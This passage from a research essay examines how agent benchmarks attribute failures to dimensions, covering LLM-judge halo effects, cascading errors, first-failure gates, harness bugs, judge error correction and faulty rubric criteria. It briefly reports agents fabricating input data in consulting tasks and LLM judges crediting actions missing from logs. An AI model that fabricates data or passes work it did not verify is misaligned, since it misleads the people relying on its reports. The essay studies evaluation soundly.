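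*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) looked for this halo effect in twelve language models that scored 2,377 student essays. For the Portuguese essays, the models gave separate scores for five competencies. A good essay should do well on several of them, so a correlation between the scores isn't enough to show a halo. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the effects of essay quality, judge strictness and the difficulty of each competency, then checked whether the remaining errors were correlated.

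Model judges showed a halo effect when they produced all the scores in a single call, and scoring each dimension in a separate call halved the effect. An initial comparison suggested that the models' halo was at least as strong as that of trained human raters, but a closer comparison on the same essay tests found no credible evidence that it was stronger. The result for separate calls is exploratory, and judging an essay is simpler than judging a long agent run.

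*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) also treats separate judgments as the main method, citing research on halo in human ratings going back to 1920. Judging a rubric one criterion at a time requires many more calls, but the paper reports a much smaller increase in cost.

Adding a second judge is a less promising remedy. In all seven of Rao and Callison-Burch's sets of graded ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Averaging the scores of two language models, as PatientAgentBench does, could therefore leave much of a shared halo effect in place.

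### Using the test with a dozen models

An agent benchmark often has only about a dozen models, far fewer than the thousands of candidates who may take an exam. The published averages for PatientAgentBench's ten models are still enough for a rough trial of Haberman's test.

| | Safety | Triage |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the overall score | 0.996 | 0.93 |
| Variation that the overall score accounts for | 99% | 87% |
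| Approximate reliability of the dimension's average | 0.998 | 0.997 |

The reliabilities are close to 1 because each model had 1,200 conversations, so chance in the choice of scenarios has little effect on the scores. Triage clearly adds information beyond the overall score. Safety adds almost none, because the overall score already predicts it very closely. Part of the correlation between safety and the overall score is built in, since safety has the largest weight in the overall score. A halo effect may also account for some of it.

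Sinharay and colleagues warn that a weak subscore does not necessarily become useful when averaged over a large group. For example, more conversations would make the safety score more precise but not more distinct from the total.

Even the triage result depends heavily on a few models. With ten models, the 95% interval for triage's correlation of 0.93 with the overall score runs from about 0.73 to 0.98. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the overall score would account for 92% of the variation in triage instead of 87%, so over a third of the unexplained variation comes from this one model.

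The choice of models also affects how closely a dimension tracks the total score. When the models range from small open ones to the best commercial ones, almost any dimension will track the total, because the strong models are better at nearly everything. Among the top four models in PatientAgentBench, the correlation between triage and the overall score is only about 0.5. Four models are far too few to establish a correlation, but a customer choosing among the best agents would care about differences within that group. Models from the same developer also tend to resemble one another, so ten models provide less evidence than ten independent ones would.

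With smaller benchmarks, the test may be inconclusive. Suppose the correlation between a dimension and the total is 0.80 across twelve models. The 95% interval is about 0.42 to 0.94, even before correcting for noise in the scores. The break-even point in the example with reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.90 was 0.82, so the dimension could fall on either side of it.

Evaluators can answer the same question more directly by splitting the tasks into two random halves and checking whether a model's triage score on one half predicts its triage score on the other better than its total does. Sinharay and colleagues did this with their ten-question tests and found that science scores on one version correlated 0.42 with science scores on another, but 0.50 with the combined mathematics and science score. Repeating the split many times shows how much the result depends on the choice of tasks, but it can't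 make up for having few models. The method also requires each model's results on every task, which a table of failure shares like the one in *PhysicianBench* does not contain.

Counting every run as a separate candidate would produce thousands of data points, but the correlations would partly reflect task difficulty rather than differences between agents, because runs on hard tasks tend to do badly on every dimension.

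A dimension can fail Haberman's test and still be useful to a developer. If every laboratory agent met 40% of the analysis criteria, the analysis score would not help anyone choose between them, but it would show that they all had trouble with analysis on those tasks.

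## When one error fails several criteria

Dimension scores can rise and fall together because of a halo effect or because a single error fails criteria in several dimensions. One run from the benchmark of Liu and colleagues has failures in all four of their categories, and one wrong diagnosis caused much of the damage.

### A misdiagnosis and its consequences

In this run, Claude Opus 4.6 acted as an endocrinologist for a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of the hormone cortisol. She had reported tiredness and unstable blood pressure despite taking hydrocortisone as a replacement. The agent had to work out the cause of her disease, assess her dose and save a management plan.

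The disease has two main forms. In primary disease, the adrenal glands are damaged and usually also stop making aldosterone, a hormone that helps the body retain salt. In secondary disease, the pituitary gland stimulates the adrenal glands too little, but they still make aldosterone. This patient had secondary disease, which her doctors attributed to long-term use of steroid eye drops and opioids.

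The agent found this diagnosis stated outright in a telephone note, yet it called the disease primary in its plan. It mainly cited a high level of renin, an enzyme that rises when the body lacks aldosterone. But the same lab results included an aldosterone level of 37.0 ng/dL, whereas primary disease normally lowers aldosterone. The patient was also taking valsartan, a blood-pressure drug that raises renin.

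The agent then recommended fludrocortisone, which replaces aldosterone. This is standard treatment for primary disease, but this patient did not need it. The drug can raise blood pressure, and hers had already reached 164/86.

| Category | What went wrong | Link to the misdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | The agent retrieved the coded diagnosis but left it out of its plan. | Unclear |
| Clinical reasoning | The agent called the disease primary and recommended fludrocortisone. | The misdiagnosis itself, and a direct result of it |
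| Action execution | The agent named a cardiology referral but never ordered it. | Unclear |
| Documentation | The saved plan gave the wrong cause and treatment. | A direct result |

The retrieval failure cannot explain the misdiagnosis. The omitted code stood for adrenal insufficiency of an unspecified type, so including it would not have let the agent determine which form the patient had.

The missing referral is harder to classify. Liu and colleagues describe the referral as urgent and treat the missing order as a failure to carry out the plan. But in the printed plan, the agent would refer the patient only if blood pressure remained poorly controlled after four to six weeks. Placing no order that day fit this plan, so the error may have been the decision to wait. That decision could also have followed from the misdiagnosis, because a doctor who blames unstable blood pressure on missing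 aldosterone might try fludrocortisone first. To find out, an evaluator would have to correct the diagnosis and rerun the agent from there.

Parts of the plan were unaffected by the error. The agent raised the hydrocortisone dose from 15 to 20 mg a day, within the range given in the task, and reminded the patient to take more during illness.

### Cascades in documentation

A cascade is an early error that makes later criteria fail. Cascades were the main subtype of documentation failure for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Even if cascades caused only half of these failures, that half would make up about 14% of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints and 11% of Claude's. Training the agents to write better notes would prevent few of them.

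Cascades may also help explain why documentation makes up a larger share of stronger models' failures. Suppose a note passes only if five earlier steps are right, and an agent gets each step wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. The note then fails in 83% of runs. For a stronger agent that gets each step wrong 20% of the time, the note fails in 67% of runs. Step errors fall by a third but failed notes by only about a fifth, so documentation's share of the failures rises even if both agents write equally well.

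### The order of the gates in ClinLens

Evaluators can avoid counting a cascade several times by using a first-failure rule, which assigns each failed run only to the first failure found in a fixed order, but the result then depends on that order.

In *ClinLens*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write code to analyse hospital data. Each task concerns a named patient, whose records may cover several admissions, stays in intensive care and scans. The agent submits intermediate files along with its answer so that the evaluator can check how it got there. The researchers used a sequence of six gates to sort failures on 101 of the 126 tasks, across ten combinations of model and agent framework (1,010 runs in total).

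| Gate | What it checks | Runs that reached it | First failures | Failure rate at the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Required files are present and readable | 1,010 | 78 | 7.7% |
| Patient | Data belong to the right patient | 932 | 33 | 3.5% |
| Episode | Data belong to the right admissions, stays and scans | 899 | 840 | 93.4% |
| Time | Data fall within the right time windows | 59 | 2 | 3.4% |
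| Analysis | Patient groups, evidence and calculations are valid | 57 | 57 | 100% |
| Final answer | The answer matches the reference | 0 | 0 | |

Episode selection accounts for 83.2% of the first failures. In one kind of task, agents compared heart scans that were not consecutive. In another, they linked the same chest X-ray to more than one admission. These errors change which data enter the analysis before the agent calculates anything.

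Analysis accounts for only 5.6% of first failures, but every run that reached the analysis gate failed there. Agents might be just as bad at analysis as at choosing episodes. The first-failure counts don't show whether they are, because 94% of the runs failed before reaching that gate. For the same reason, having only two failures at the time gate is poor evidence that agents handle time windows well.

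Zhu and colleagues warn that the first failure recorded depends on the order of the evaluator's checks, and that early failures can hide later ones. In 55 of their runs, the agent gave the right final answer but failed the episode gate, and these runs apparently all failed the time alignment check too. If the evaluator had checked time before episodes, all 55 would have counted as time failures, even though the agents had done nothing differently.

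Checking episodes first is still sensible, because an agent that picks the wrong admission will often use the wrong time window as a result. The researchers also have some evidence that does not depend on the order of the checks. They rated how much episode linking each of 60 tasks required and compared this with how often agents passed every check. For each standard deviation increase in episode linking, the pass rate was about 20 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 10 to 30).

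That estimate is fragile, however. All the complete passes came from three of the 20 task templates, and all three were prediction tasks, which the gate analysis leaves out. The ten combinations also exclude the study's best system, GPT-5.6-Sol with Codex, which passed every check on 29.4% of tasks. Its failures might be distributed differently.

### The earliest supported mistake

Another way to choose one failure per run is to follow the order of events. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. In its main test, a simulated user adds requirements in stages and reports faults, and the agent must keep earlier features working. Twelve models attempted 61 tasks each, and 263 of the 732 runs failed. For each failed run, the researchers labelled "the earliest supported mistake explaining the later outcome".

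This rule requires more of the evaluator than the gates do. The evaluator must identify an early mistake that is supported by evidence and explains what happened later. In one run, Grok 4.6 was extending a chat application. It got the first stage working after a correction, then introduced a crash while revising the second. The crash persisted through the four remaining stages. By the end, the agent met one of six requirements and had caused 15 regressions, cases where a working feature broke. Counting unmet requirements gives five failures and counting regressions gives 15, but the earliest-mistake rule gives one.

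Counting each failed run once gives a different breakdown from counting every unmet requirement. Feng and colleagues attribute 69 failures to code that would not build or run and 70 to features that behaved incorrectly, so the two categories look equally important when each run counts once. But 65 of the 69 broken programs met none of the final requirements, while 58 of the 70 with incorrect behaviour met some. Counting unmet requirements would give broken programs more weight.

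The evidence for the labels is uneven. Models failed 155 times on tasks that at least one other model solved, and direct evidence from running the code supports the label in 147 of those cases. The other 108 failures came from nine tasks that no model solved, so there was no successful run for comparison. These nine tasks produced 35 of the 39 failures attributed to inconsistent shared state, in which parts of a program disagree about the same information. The conclusion that this problem is typical of the hardest tasks therefore rests on the weaker evidence.

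A single label per run would also have hidden the most common problem, inadequate testing. Feng and colleagues added secondary labels for faults in testing and repair. In 198 of the 263 failed runs (75.3%), the agent either did not test the feature as a user would use it or tested a substitute. In 140, it moved on without fixing a fault it knew about, and in 59 it kept patching a program that was already broken. These labels overlap, so their counts add up to 151% of the failed runs. A missing test does not create a bug, but a good test could have led the agent to fix it, so avoiding either the bug or the testing mistake might have saved the run.

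### One hundred failed runs

Verdicts alone don't determine how much blame each criterion gets. Suppose an agent fails 100 runs under the all-criteria rule. In 30 it misses only a retrieval criterion, in 20 only a timing criterion, and in 50 both. If the evaluator blames each failure on the first missed criterion and checks retrieval first, retrieval gets 80% of the blame. If the evaluator checks timing first, retrieval gets 30%.

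A developer would rather know how many runs would pass after a repair. This depends on how the 50 double failures arose.

| Explanation of the 50 double failures | Runs rescued by repairing retrieval | Runs rescued by repairing timing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two faults were independent. | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| The retrieval fault caused the timing fault. | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| The timing fault caused the retrieval fault. | 30 | 70 | 100 |
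| The criteria failed only because two faults combined. | 80 | 70 | 150 |

If the faults were independent, repairing retrieval would leave the timing fault in all 50 double failures, so those runs would still fail. If poor retrieval caused the bad timing, the same repair would fix both faults. Real failures could be a mixture. If retrieval caused the timing fault in 20 of the 50 runs and the faults were independent in the rest, repairing retrieval would make 50 runs pass.

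The last row covers cases such as an agent overlooking a note about a delayed test result and also prescribing a drug without waiting for the result. Reading the note would have made it wait, and routinely waiting for results would have given it this one even if it had missed the note, so either change would have fixed both failures.

All four explanations produce the same verdicts, so no recount of the verdict table can show which is right.

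The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman described the same problem for diseases in *Causes* (1976). He treated each case of a disease as the product of several component causes that are sufficient only together. Removing any one of them prevents that case, so the fractions of cases due to each cause can sum to more than 100%. For example, the inherited disorder phenylketonuria damages the brain when a child has both a faulty enzyme and a diet containing the amino acid phenylalanine, which is present in most protein. A special diet from birth prevents most of the damage, so diet and genes each account for nearly all of it.

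A pie chart of failures by cause has to sum to 100%. It can fairly record which label each run received, but it cannot show how much fixing each cause would help when causes interact.

### Responses with a single weak criterion

Evaluators can avoid the double failures by looking only at responses with one weak criterion. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) tried this in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, using 210 responses from three agents on 70 consulting tasks. Each response got expert scores from 0 to 3 on five criteria and about 15 yes-or-no checks. To be accepted, a response had to pass at least 80% of the checks, average at least 2.5 on the criteria and have no zeros, and only 29 met all three requirements.

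The researchers define a sole-cause failure as a response that passed at least 80% of the checks but scored below 2 on exactly one criterion. They found 12 such failures. Five scored low on execution precision (whether calculations and other operations were correct), four on data integrity (whether facts and sources were accurate), and three on format. Analytical rigour and relevance were never the sole cause.

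These 12 cases are less than 7% of the 181 rejected responses. Most of the others failed too many of the yes-or-no checks to qualify for the analysis. Even in the 12, the weak criterion may not have been the only obstacle. A response needs 13 of 15 points to average 2.5, so raising the weak criterion from 1 to 2 would be enough only if the other four had at least 11 of their 12 points. Among the 42 responses that passed enough checks and had no score below 2, 13 were still rejected because their average was too low.

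The zero for analytical rigour is also easy to misread, because if poor reasoning always damages the calculations too, it can never be the sole cause of a failure, however many responses it ruins. Asthana and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the contributions of criteria that fail together. In the example of 100 runs, a sole-cause analysis would count 30 failures for retrieval and 20 for timing and leave out the other half.

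Asthana and colleagues give an example of such spreading. When an agent fabricates its input data, the calculations based on those data also come out wrong, so data integrity and execution precision fall together. These two criteria had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.74. (Some of this could be a halo effect, since one expert scored all five criteria for each response.)

The researchers use this mechanism to explain low calculation scores for OpenAI's o3-deep-research, but their figures fit Claude Opus 4.6 better.

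| | Claude Opus 4.6 | o3-deep-research |
|---|---|---|
| Responses scoring at least 2 on data integrity | 32.9% | 58.6% |
| Responses scoring at least 2 on execution precision | 30.0% | 47.1% |
| Tasks with fabricated data | 48 of 70 | 17 of 70 |
| Tasks where the agent read no files | 27 of 70 | 3 of 70 |

The last row suggests that the chain may start earlier. An agent that fails to open the client's files may invent figures and then calculate with them. In that case, fixing file access would help more than training the agent in arithmetic. This explanation is tentative because a language model derived the last two rows from the experts' comments, and its labels often differed from those of a keyword search.

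### Recording each error once

As one remedy, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) recommends that raters list each underlying error once, alongside the scores, and note every score it affects. An error can still lower several scores if it meets the definition of each.

For the adrenal run, a rater would record the misdiagnosis once and list clinical reasoning and documentation as the affected criteria. The rater would record the missing referral separately unless they found evidence that it followed from the misdiagnosis. The evaluator could then publish the number of distinct errors next to the number of failed criteria, so readers could see how many criteria each error affected.

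The main drawback is the time it takes somebody to read the runs. At the speed of Barke and colleagues' annotators, 263 failed runs would take 88 to 105 hours.

Raters may also disagree about where one error ends and another begins. One rater might treat the fludrocortisone as part of the misdiagnosis, while another might record it as a separate error, reasoning that the patient's high blood pressure should have made the agent hesitate whatever the diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested how well raters agree when they use the rubric.

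### Removing duplicate criteria

Rubric writers can also remove or merge overlapping criteria before any agent attempts the tasks, which only has to be done once per rubric. This can keep two criteria from measuring the same thing, but it does not stop cascades, because a fabricated figure will still make any calculation that uses it wrong. Asthana and colleagues began with seven general criteria plus others for particular types of task. A consulting expert reduced them to five that were meant not to overlap, yet the scores on these five still had an average correlation of about 0.60.

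Reviewing the criteria takes expert time. In *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026), four physicians reviewed criteria that a language model had written for hospital cases. They made 2,496 judgments for 230 cases, or about 11 per case. Two orthopaedic surgeons found 83.1% of the criteria for spine cases relevant, while two family doctors found 94.0% relevant for obesity cases, so the number of deletions may depend on the reviewers and their field. The physicians could judge relevance one criterion at a time, but searching for duplicates means comparing criteria with one another, and a rubric with 11 criteria has 55 pairs.

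Deleting a criterion can also remove useful information. An agent can meet the criterion "The plan recommends a cardiology referral" and fail the similar-looking "The agent orders a cardiology referral." Recommending an action without taking it was the most common kind of action failure that Liu and colleagues found.

Sometimes rewriting a criterion works better than deleting it. Mathematics examiners often give credit for correct working after an early mistake, and a rubric can do the same by giving credit if the note accurately records the diagnosis the agent reached. The adrenal plan would probably pass, so the documentation category would no longer count the misdiagnosis a second time. But the plan would still recommend a drug that could harm the patient, so the rewritten criterion should be used in the error analysis, and the original should stay in the score.

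## Errors by the judge, the test software and the tasks

Some criteria fail because the agent made a mistake, such as a wrong diagnosis, which can fail several criteria at once. Others fail for reasons that have little to do with the agent, such as the test software rejecting a valid order or the judge overlooking an entry in the log. A breakdown by dimension counts both kinds of failure together. Failures of the second kind are rarely spread evenly across dimensions, so they can change which dimension looks weakest.

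### Six bugs in HealthCraft

While developing HealthCraft, Dent fixed six bugs in the software around the agents:

1. The evaluator ignored some qualifiers when it read the inputs of tool calls.
2. The tool descriptions that agents saw did not match the rules that the server enforced, so the server rejected some reasonable calls.
3. Some patient records lacked links that certain criteria required.
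4. Some prompts contained the policy text twice, which pushed clinical information out of the space available.
5. If the full medical reference failed to load, the software silently fell back on five conditions instead of 370.
6. The transfer tool marked a transfer as complete before it logged the receiving hospital's confirmation.

The last bug could make agents wrongly appear weak at temporal sequencing. If a criterion required confirmation before transfer, every agent that used the tool could fail it, however carefully it worked. The bug did not crash the run, so it would not be among the crashes that Chen and colleagues counted as harness faults.

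Scores changed considerably between the seventh pilot and the eighth, which had all six fixes.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward before | 0.730 | 0.264 |
| Average reward after | 0.634 | 0.546 |
| Pass rate before | 26.8% | 4.6% |
| Pass rate after | 24.8% | 12.6% |

Claude leads both before and after in these figures, although Dent writes that the models changed places. Claude's lead in average reward shrank from 0.466 to 0.088. Dent says faulty tools hurt GPT-5.4 more because it follows the parameter names in a tool's description literally, while Claude adapts when it gets an error message. Coping with faulty tools is a real ability, but a breakdown by clinical dimension would have shown a lack of it as poor clinical skill.

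Dent also ran the corrected evaluator on the old runs, and 611 verdicts changed, which is about 4.5% of all verdicts if that pilot had as many runs as the final one. Of the 611, 602 went from met to unmet, so the old evaluator seems to have been mostly too lenient. This is hard to reconcile with Dent's claim that the first bug made some safety-critical criteria impossible to meet. Ignoring a qualifier usually makes a criterion easier to meet, since any CT scan would then satisfy "orders a CT scan with contrast".

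Re-scoring the same runs isolates the effect of the evaluator. Nearly all the changed verdicts lowered scores, so they cannot explain GPT-5.4's improvement. That must have come from the new runs, through repaired tools or prompts, or chance. Dent does not credit any single fix, because all six were introduced together and he did not test them separately. He judged that rebuilding the old version to switch bugs on and off would probably introduce new faults. Publishing the average reward of the re-scored old runs would be an easier, partial solution, separating the evaluator's effect from everything else.

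The fixes did not remove every bug. In the eighth pilot, the simulator still rejected correctly written orders for blood products.

### Checking the judge against the log

Language models judge 63.5% of HealthCraft's criteria. GPT-5.4 judges Claude's runs and Claude judges GPT-5.4's, so neither grades itself. But because the two agents have different judges, a difference between the judges can look like a difference between the agents.

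Dent reports a kappa of 0.553 for the judging but describes the sample in two ways. The main text describes 100 runs, each graded twice. An appendix describes 100 criteria, each graded three times to see whether the judge would repeat its verdict. The first description suggests that the kappa measures agreement between graders, and the second suggests that it measures a judge's consistency with itself. Neither measures accuracy, because a judge that always credited a missing order would be perfectly consistent.

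A second audit comes closer to measuring accuracy. Dent took 44 criteria that language models had judged and wrote a program to check each one against the log, for example by searching for an order for a particular drug. With two agents and three runs each, this gave 264 pairs of verdicts. The judge and the program agreed on 76.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.402. Together with the judge's pass rate of 79.5%, these figures fit only one table of counts:

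| | Program: met | Program: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 162 | 48 | 210 |
| Judge: not met | 15 | 39 | 54 |
| Total | 177 | 87 | 264 |

If the program was right, the judge passed 55% of the true failures and failed 8% of the true passes. The failure rate was 20% according to the judge and 33% according to the program.

In 46 of the 63 disagreements, the judge credited the agent with an action even though the log contained no successful matching call. Five of these cases involved safety-critical criteria, where a false pass can prevent a run from receiving a reward of zero.

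The program can also be wrong. A fixed rule sorted the disagreements by checking possible explanations one at a time, so it could count an order that an agent tried and failed to place as one the judge made up. Dent will not use 26 of the 44 programs for scoring until physicians have confirmed them. The 44 criteria also translate easily into a search of the log, so the judge's error rate on the other criteria could be quite different.

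The rejected blood orders show that the agent's errors can be hard to separate from the software's. Dent wanted to credit agents for valid orders that the simulator had refused. His first program accepted any error message as proof of an attempt, so it credited a GPT-5.4 run in which 12 of 13 tool errors occurred because the agent left out a required field. The revised program accepts only error codes that indicate a fault in the simulator.

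### How unequal judge error distorts a breakdown

Suppose agents truly fail a fraction r of the criteria in a dimension. The judge wrongly passes a fraction a of these failures and wrongly fails a fraction b of the criteria that agents met. The recorded failures then consist of the true failures that the judge caught, r(1 − a), and its false alarms, (1 − r)b:

observed failure rate = r(1 − a) + (1 − r)b

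Suppose a rubric has two dimensions, omissions and wrong orders, with 1,000 criteria each, and agents fail 20% of the criteria in both. The judge has a 5% false-alarm rate in both dimensions, but it misses 40% of the omissions and only 10% of the wrong orders.

| | Omissions | Wrong orders |
|---|---|---|
| True failures | 200 | 200 |
| True failures that the judge catches | 120 | 180 |
| False alarms among the 800 true passes | 40 | 40 |
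| Recorded failures | 160 | 220 |
| Observed failure rate | 16% | 22% |

The agent now seems clearly worse at placing correct orders than at remembering them, though it is equally bad at both. The failure shares are wrong too, at 42% and 58% instead of 50% each. More runs would only make the wrong rates more precise.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the share of positive results is a bad estimate and gave the adjustment now known as the Rogan–Gladen correction. It solves the formula above for r:

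r = (observed rate − b) / (1 − a − b)

For omissions this gives (0.16 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.40 − 0.05), or 0.11 / 0.55, which is 20%. For wrong orders it gives 0.17 / 0.85, which is also 20%.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of a and b, which have to come from verdicts that experts or reliable programs have checked, separately for each dimension. If an evaluator estimated the 40% from 50 true omissions, the 95% interval would be about 26% to 54%, and the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from 16% to 27%. The correction can give a negative rate if the observed rate is below b. When a and b sum to 1, the judge does no better than chance and the formula divides by zero.

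### Errors that judges miss

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) measured how judges' error rates differ by type of mistake. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs on MedAgentBench, 56 of them scripted, and made 416 copies, each with one deliberate error. Six open-weight models then judged the originals and the copies. The table shows the judges' average detection rate when they saw the whole run, next to the rate for the benchmark's own grading program.

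| Deliberate error | Judges | Benchmark's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 99% | 100% |
| Wrong patient | 98% | 100% |
| Required lab check skipped | 95% | 0% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 95% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 93% | 100% |
| Action reported as done but never submitted | 80% | 100% |
| Decision contradicts a lab result | 78% | 100% |
| Value misreported | 49% | 100% |

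The benchmark's grader caught every error except the skipped lab checks, and it passed all 38 of those. A breakdown based on this grader would show the agent following that part of the protocol every time. No correction could recover the true rate, because the grader gives the same verdict whether or not the agent does the check.

False alarms also varied by type of error. For misreported values, the judges flagged the faulty copies 45 percentage points more often than the correct originals, so they flagged about 4% of the originals. For skipped lab checks, the difference was at most 74 points, so they flagged at least 21% of the originals. If an agent made each error at 20% of its opportunities, its observed failure rate would be 13% for misreported values and at least 36% for skipped checks. However, most of the correct runs with medication orders were scripts, and judges may flag real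 runs less often.

The judges' accuracy depended more on what they were shown than on how Ghafouri instructed them. When they saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs and could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. Adding the record system's responses to the tool calls raised discrimination on misreported values by 64 points, because the judges could compare each value with its source. Adding the agent's reasoning lowered it by 18 points. Ghafouri also reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found 9 in which the judge had noted in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the record.

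False alarms distort the results most when true failures are rare. Ghafouri calculates that only 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs contained a fault, and 63% if 5% did. Agents may fail some safety criteria in only about 1% of runs, and most of the failures recorded for those criteria would then be the judge's mistakes.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied LLM judges that assess clinical notes written by AI systems from recorded consultations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error. In 293 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained an added or altered one. Counting ties as half, so that guessing would give 50%, the eight judge designs ranked the flawed note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs with added or altered content but in only 50% to 63%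 of pairs with omissions.

In practice, a judge sees one note without the paired version to compare it with. One judge design, which asked eight times whether the note was faithful and complete, flagged 42.3% of notes with an omission and 32.1% of notes without one. If the true share of notes with omissions doubled from 20% to 40%, the share flagged would rise only from 34% to 36%. An evaluator could hardly notice that change, let alone correct for the judge's error.

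Fox and colleagues think asking the judge "is anything missing?" fails because an omission leaves no text to point to. Their remedy is to list the facts established in the consultation and check the note for each one. The best version did much better than before, but it still detected only 36.9% of notes with an omission, and it flagged 6.2% of complete ones.

Ghafouri's judges caught 95% of skipped lab checks, which seems to contradict omission blindness. A likely reason is that the tasks were short and made it fairly clear which check had to come first. A criterion such as "The agent orders a second lactate test" also specifies what to look for, while "The handover note is complete" does not. Omission blindness should therefore be worse for broad criteria than for specific ones. But specific wording isn't always enough, because many of the HealthCraft criteria on which the judge credited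 missing actions named a specific order. Those runs could be long, with a median of about 49 turns for Claude, and a judge may assume that an order exists instead of searching for it.

### Changing the judge

An evaluator without a reliable answer key can at least check the judge against a second one. In *Harness-IF*, GPT-5.2 took part in about 87% of the verdicts, so Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge 200 of them again. Both models gave a clear verdict in 116 cases and agreed on 62.1% of these, with a kappa of 0.163, not far above chance. Individual agents' pass rates changed by −40 to +33 percentage points under the second judge.

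The small sample makes those swings look worse than they are. The 12 agents averaged fewer than ten of the 116 verdicts each, so four changed verdicts could move an agent's pass rate by 40 points. The sample also had equal numbers of common and rare kinds of rule, so agreement on the full benchmark may differ. But the 116 verdicts exclude every case in which either judge thought the rule did not apply, so the kappa does not count disagreements about whether a rule applied. An earlier comparison of a similar automatic judge with human labels was more encouraging, with 69.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.515 on 919 verdicts.

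Huang and colleagues respond by emphasising comparisons between models, which all had the same judge. This is sensible for ranking models, although a judge can still favour one model's style. Comparisons between dimensions are still exposed to the judge's errors. A judge that is lenient about omissions and strict about wrong orders distorts the breakdown in the same direction for every model, so a pattern that appears in all 12 models may come from the judge.

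For this reason, the similar failure rates for rules that demand something (23.8%) and rules that forbid something (20.8%) could be misleading. If the judge had the error rates in the invented example, the true rates would be 34% and 19%. Nobody has measured the real error rates, so the judge's errors might instead hide a small difference or create one where none exists.

The way evaluators check a rule may also affect the failure rates in a breakdown. In *Harness-IF*, rules judged only by the language model had a pass rate of 72.6%, compared with 86.1% for rules checked by text patterns. The two sets contain different rules, so the judge may not be stricter than the text patterns. But if the language model judges a much larger share of one family's rules than another's, part of the gap between the families could come from the checking method. Publishing each family's failure rate separately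 for each method would show how much the ranking of families depends on the method. Huang and colleagues did not keep the individual verdicts from the change of judge, so readers cannot check whether the change altered that ranking.

### Faulty criteria

Even a perfect judge can record a false failure if the criterion is faulty. For their hospital benchmark, Nagar and colleagues divide each patient's record at a point in time, give a model only the earlier part, and ask it what to do next. A second language model, given the whole record, writes the question, a reference answer and the criteria. The published method requires the question to be answerable from the earlier part alone but does not state the same requirement for each criterion, so a criterion could depend on information the tested model was not given.

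Criteria written with hindsight can penalise reasonable decisions. If a patient with mild breathlessness turns out two days later to have a blood clot in the lung, a criterion might require an immediate scan for clots and mark down a doctor who decided reasonably on the facts available. Such criteria can also treat one team's choice as the only correct answer. Nagar and colleagues excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so that the later records would reflect successful care, but a good outcome doesn't show that other treatments would have failed.

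The criteria for accuracy, completeness and awareness of context refer to what happened next, while those for communication and following instructions concern presentation. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 59.6% on completeness, 69.7% on accuracy and 82.1% on context, but 93.8% on communication and 89.1% on instructions. Nagar and colleagues attribute the gap partly to current models already being good at presentation. Some of it could also come from criteria that no one could have met without knowing what happened next. To check, physicians shown only the earlier events could mark each criterion as foreseeable or not, and an evaluator could recompute the scores without the unforeseeable ones.

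*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine kinds of fault in rubrics, including subjective wording, criteria that the evidence cannot settle, and criteria so rigid that they reject valid alternatives. It also reports that in 10 of 48 rubrics written by human experts, criteria worth more points tended to be less essential. A panel of five expert roles, all played by GPT-5.5, decided what was essential, so this result may partly reflect disagreement between the human authors and the model.

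Language models seem to be poor at finding faults in a rubric just by reading it. Aich and colleagues introduced known faults into sound rubrics, then showed Claude Opus 4.8 damaged and undamaged rubrics and asked it to name the fault, if any. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A statistical classifier was right 75.0% of the time, but it compared each damaged rubric with the original, which a developer would not have.

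Faulty tasks matter more as agents improve, because they can make up a larger share of the remaining failures. OpenAI audited the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro for flawed evaluations after the best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 5% of a benchmark's tasks were impossible, they would make up about 7% of an agent's failures at the lower pass rate and 25% at the higher one. If the criteria that agents could not meet were mostly about sequencing, sequencing would look like a growing weakness of the best agents.

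Huang and colleagues exclude a rule if, among five or more agents, at least half never produce the file or other output needed to test it. This removes rules that the task gave agents no fair chance to follow, but it could also hide a real weakness that most agents share.

A person who attempts the task can tell these cases apart. Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) had people carry out by hand all 175 candidate tasks for *iOSWorld*, a benchmark of agents that operate a phone. Of these tasks, 44 needed corrections. Some involved flights that did not exist, and some had criteria that referred to screens nobody could reach.

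## Testing whether a dimension names a cause

Suppose an evaluator has rewritten the faulty criteria and corrected for the judge's errors, and agents still fail temporal sequencing more often than any other dimension. Bad sequencing may cause the runs to fail, or it may only accompany the actual cause. Evaluators can investigate by comparing failed runs with successful ones, by looking for the step where a failed run went wrong, or by changing something to see whether more runs pass. Comparing runs takes the least work but is also the least conclusive.

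### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

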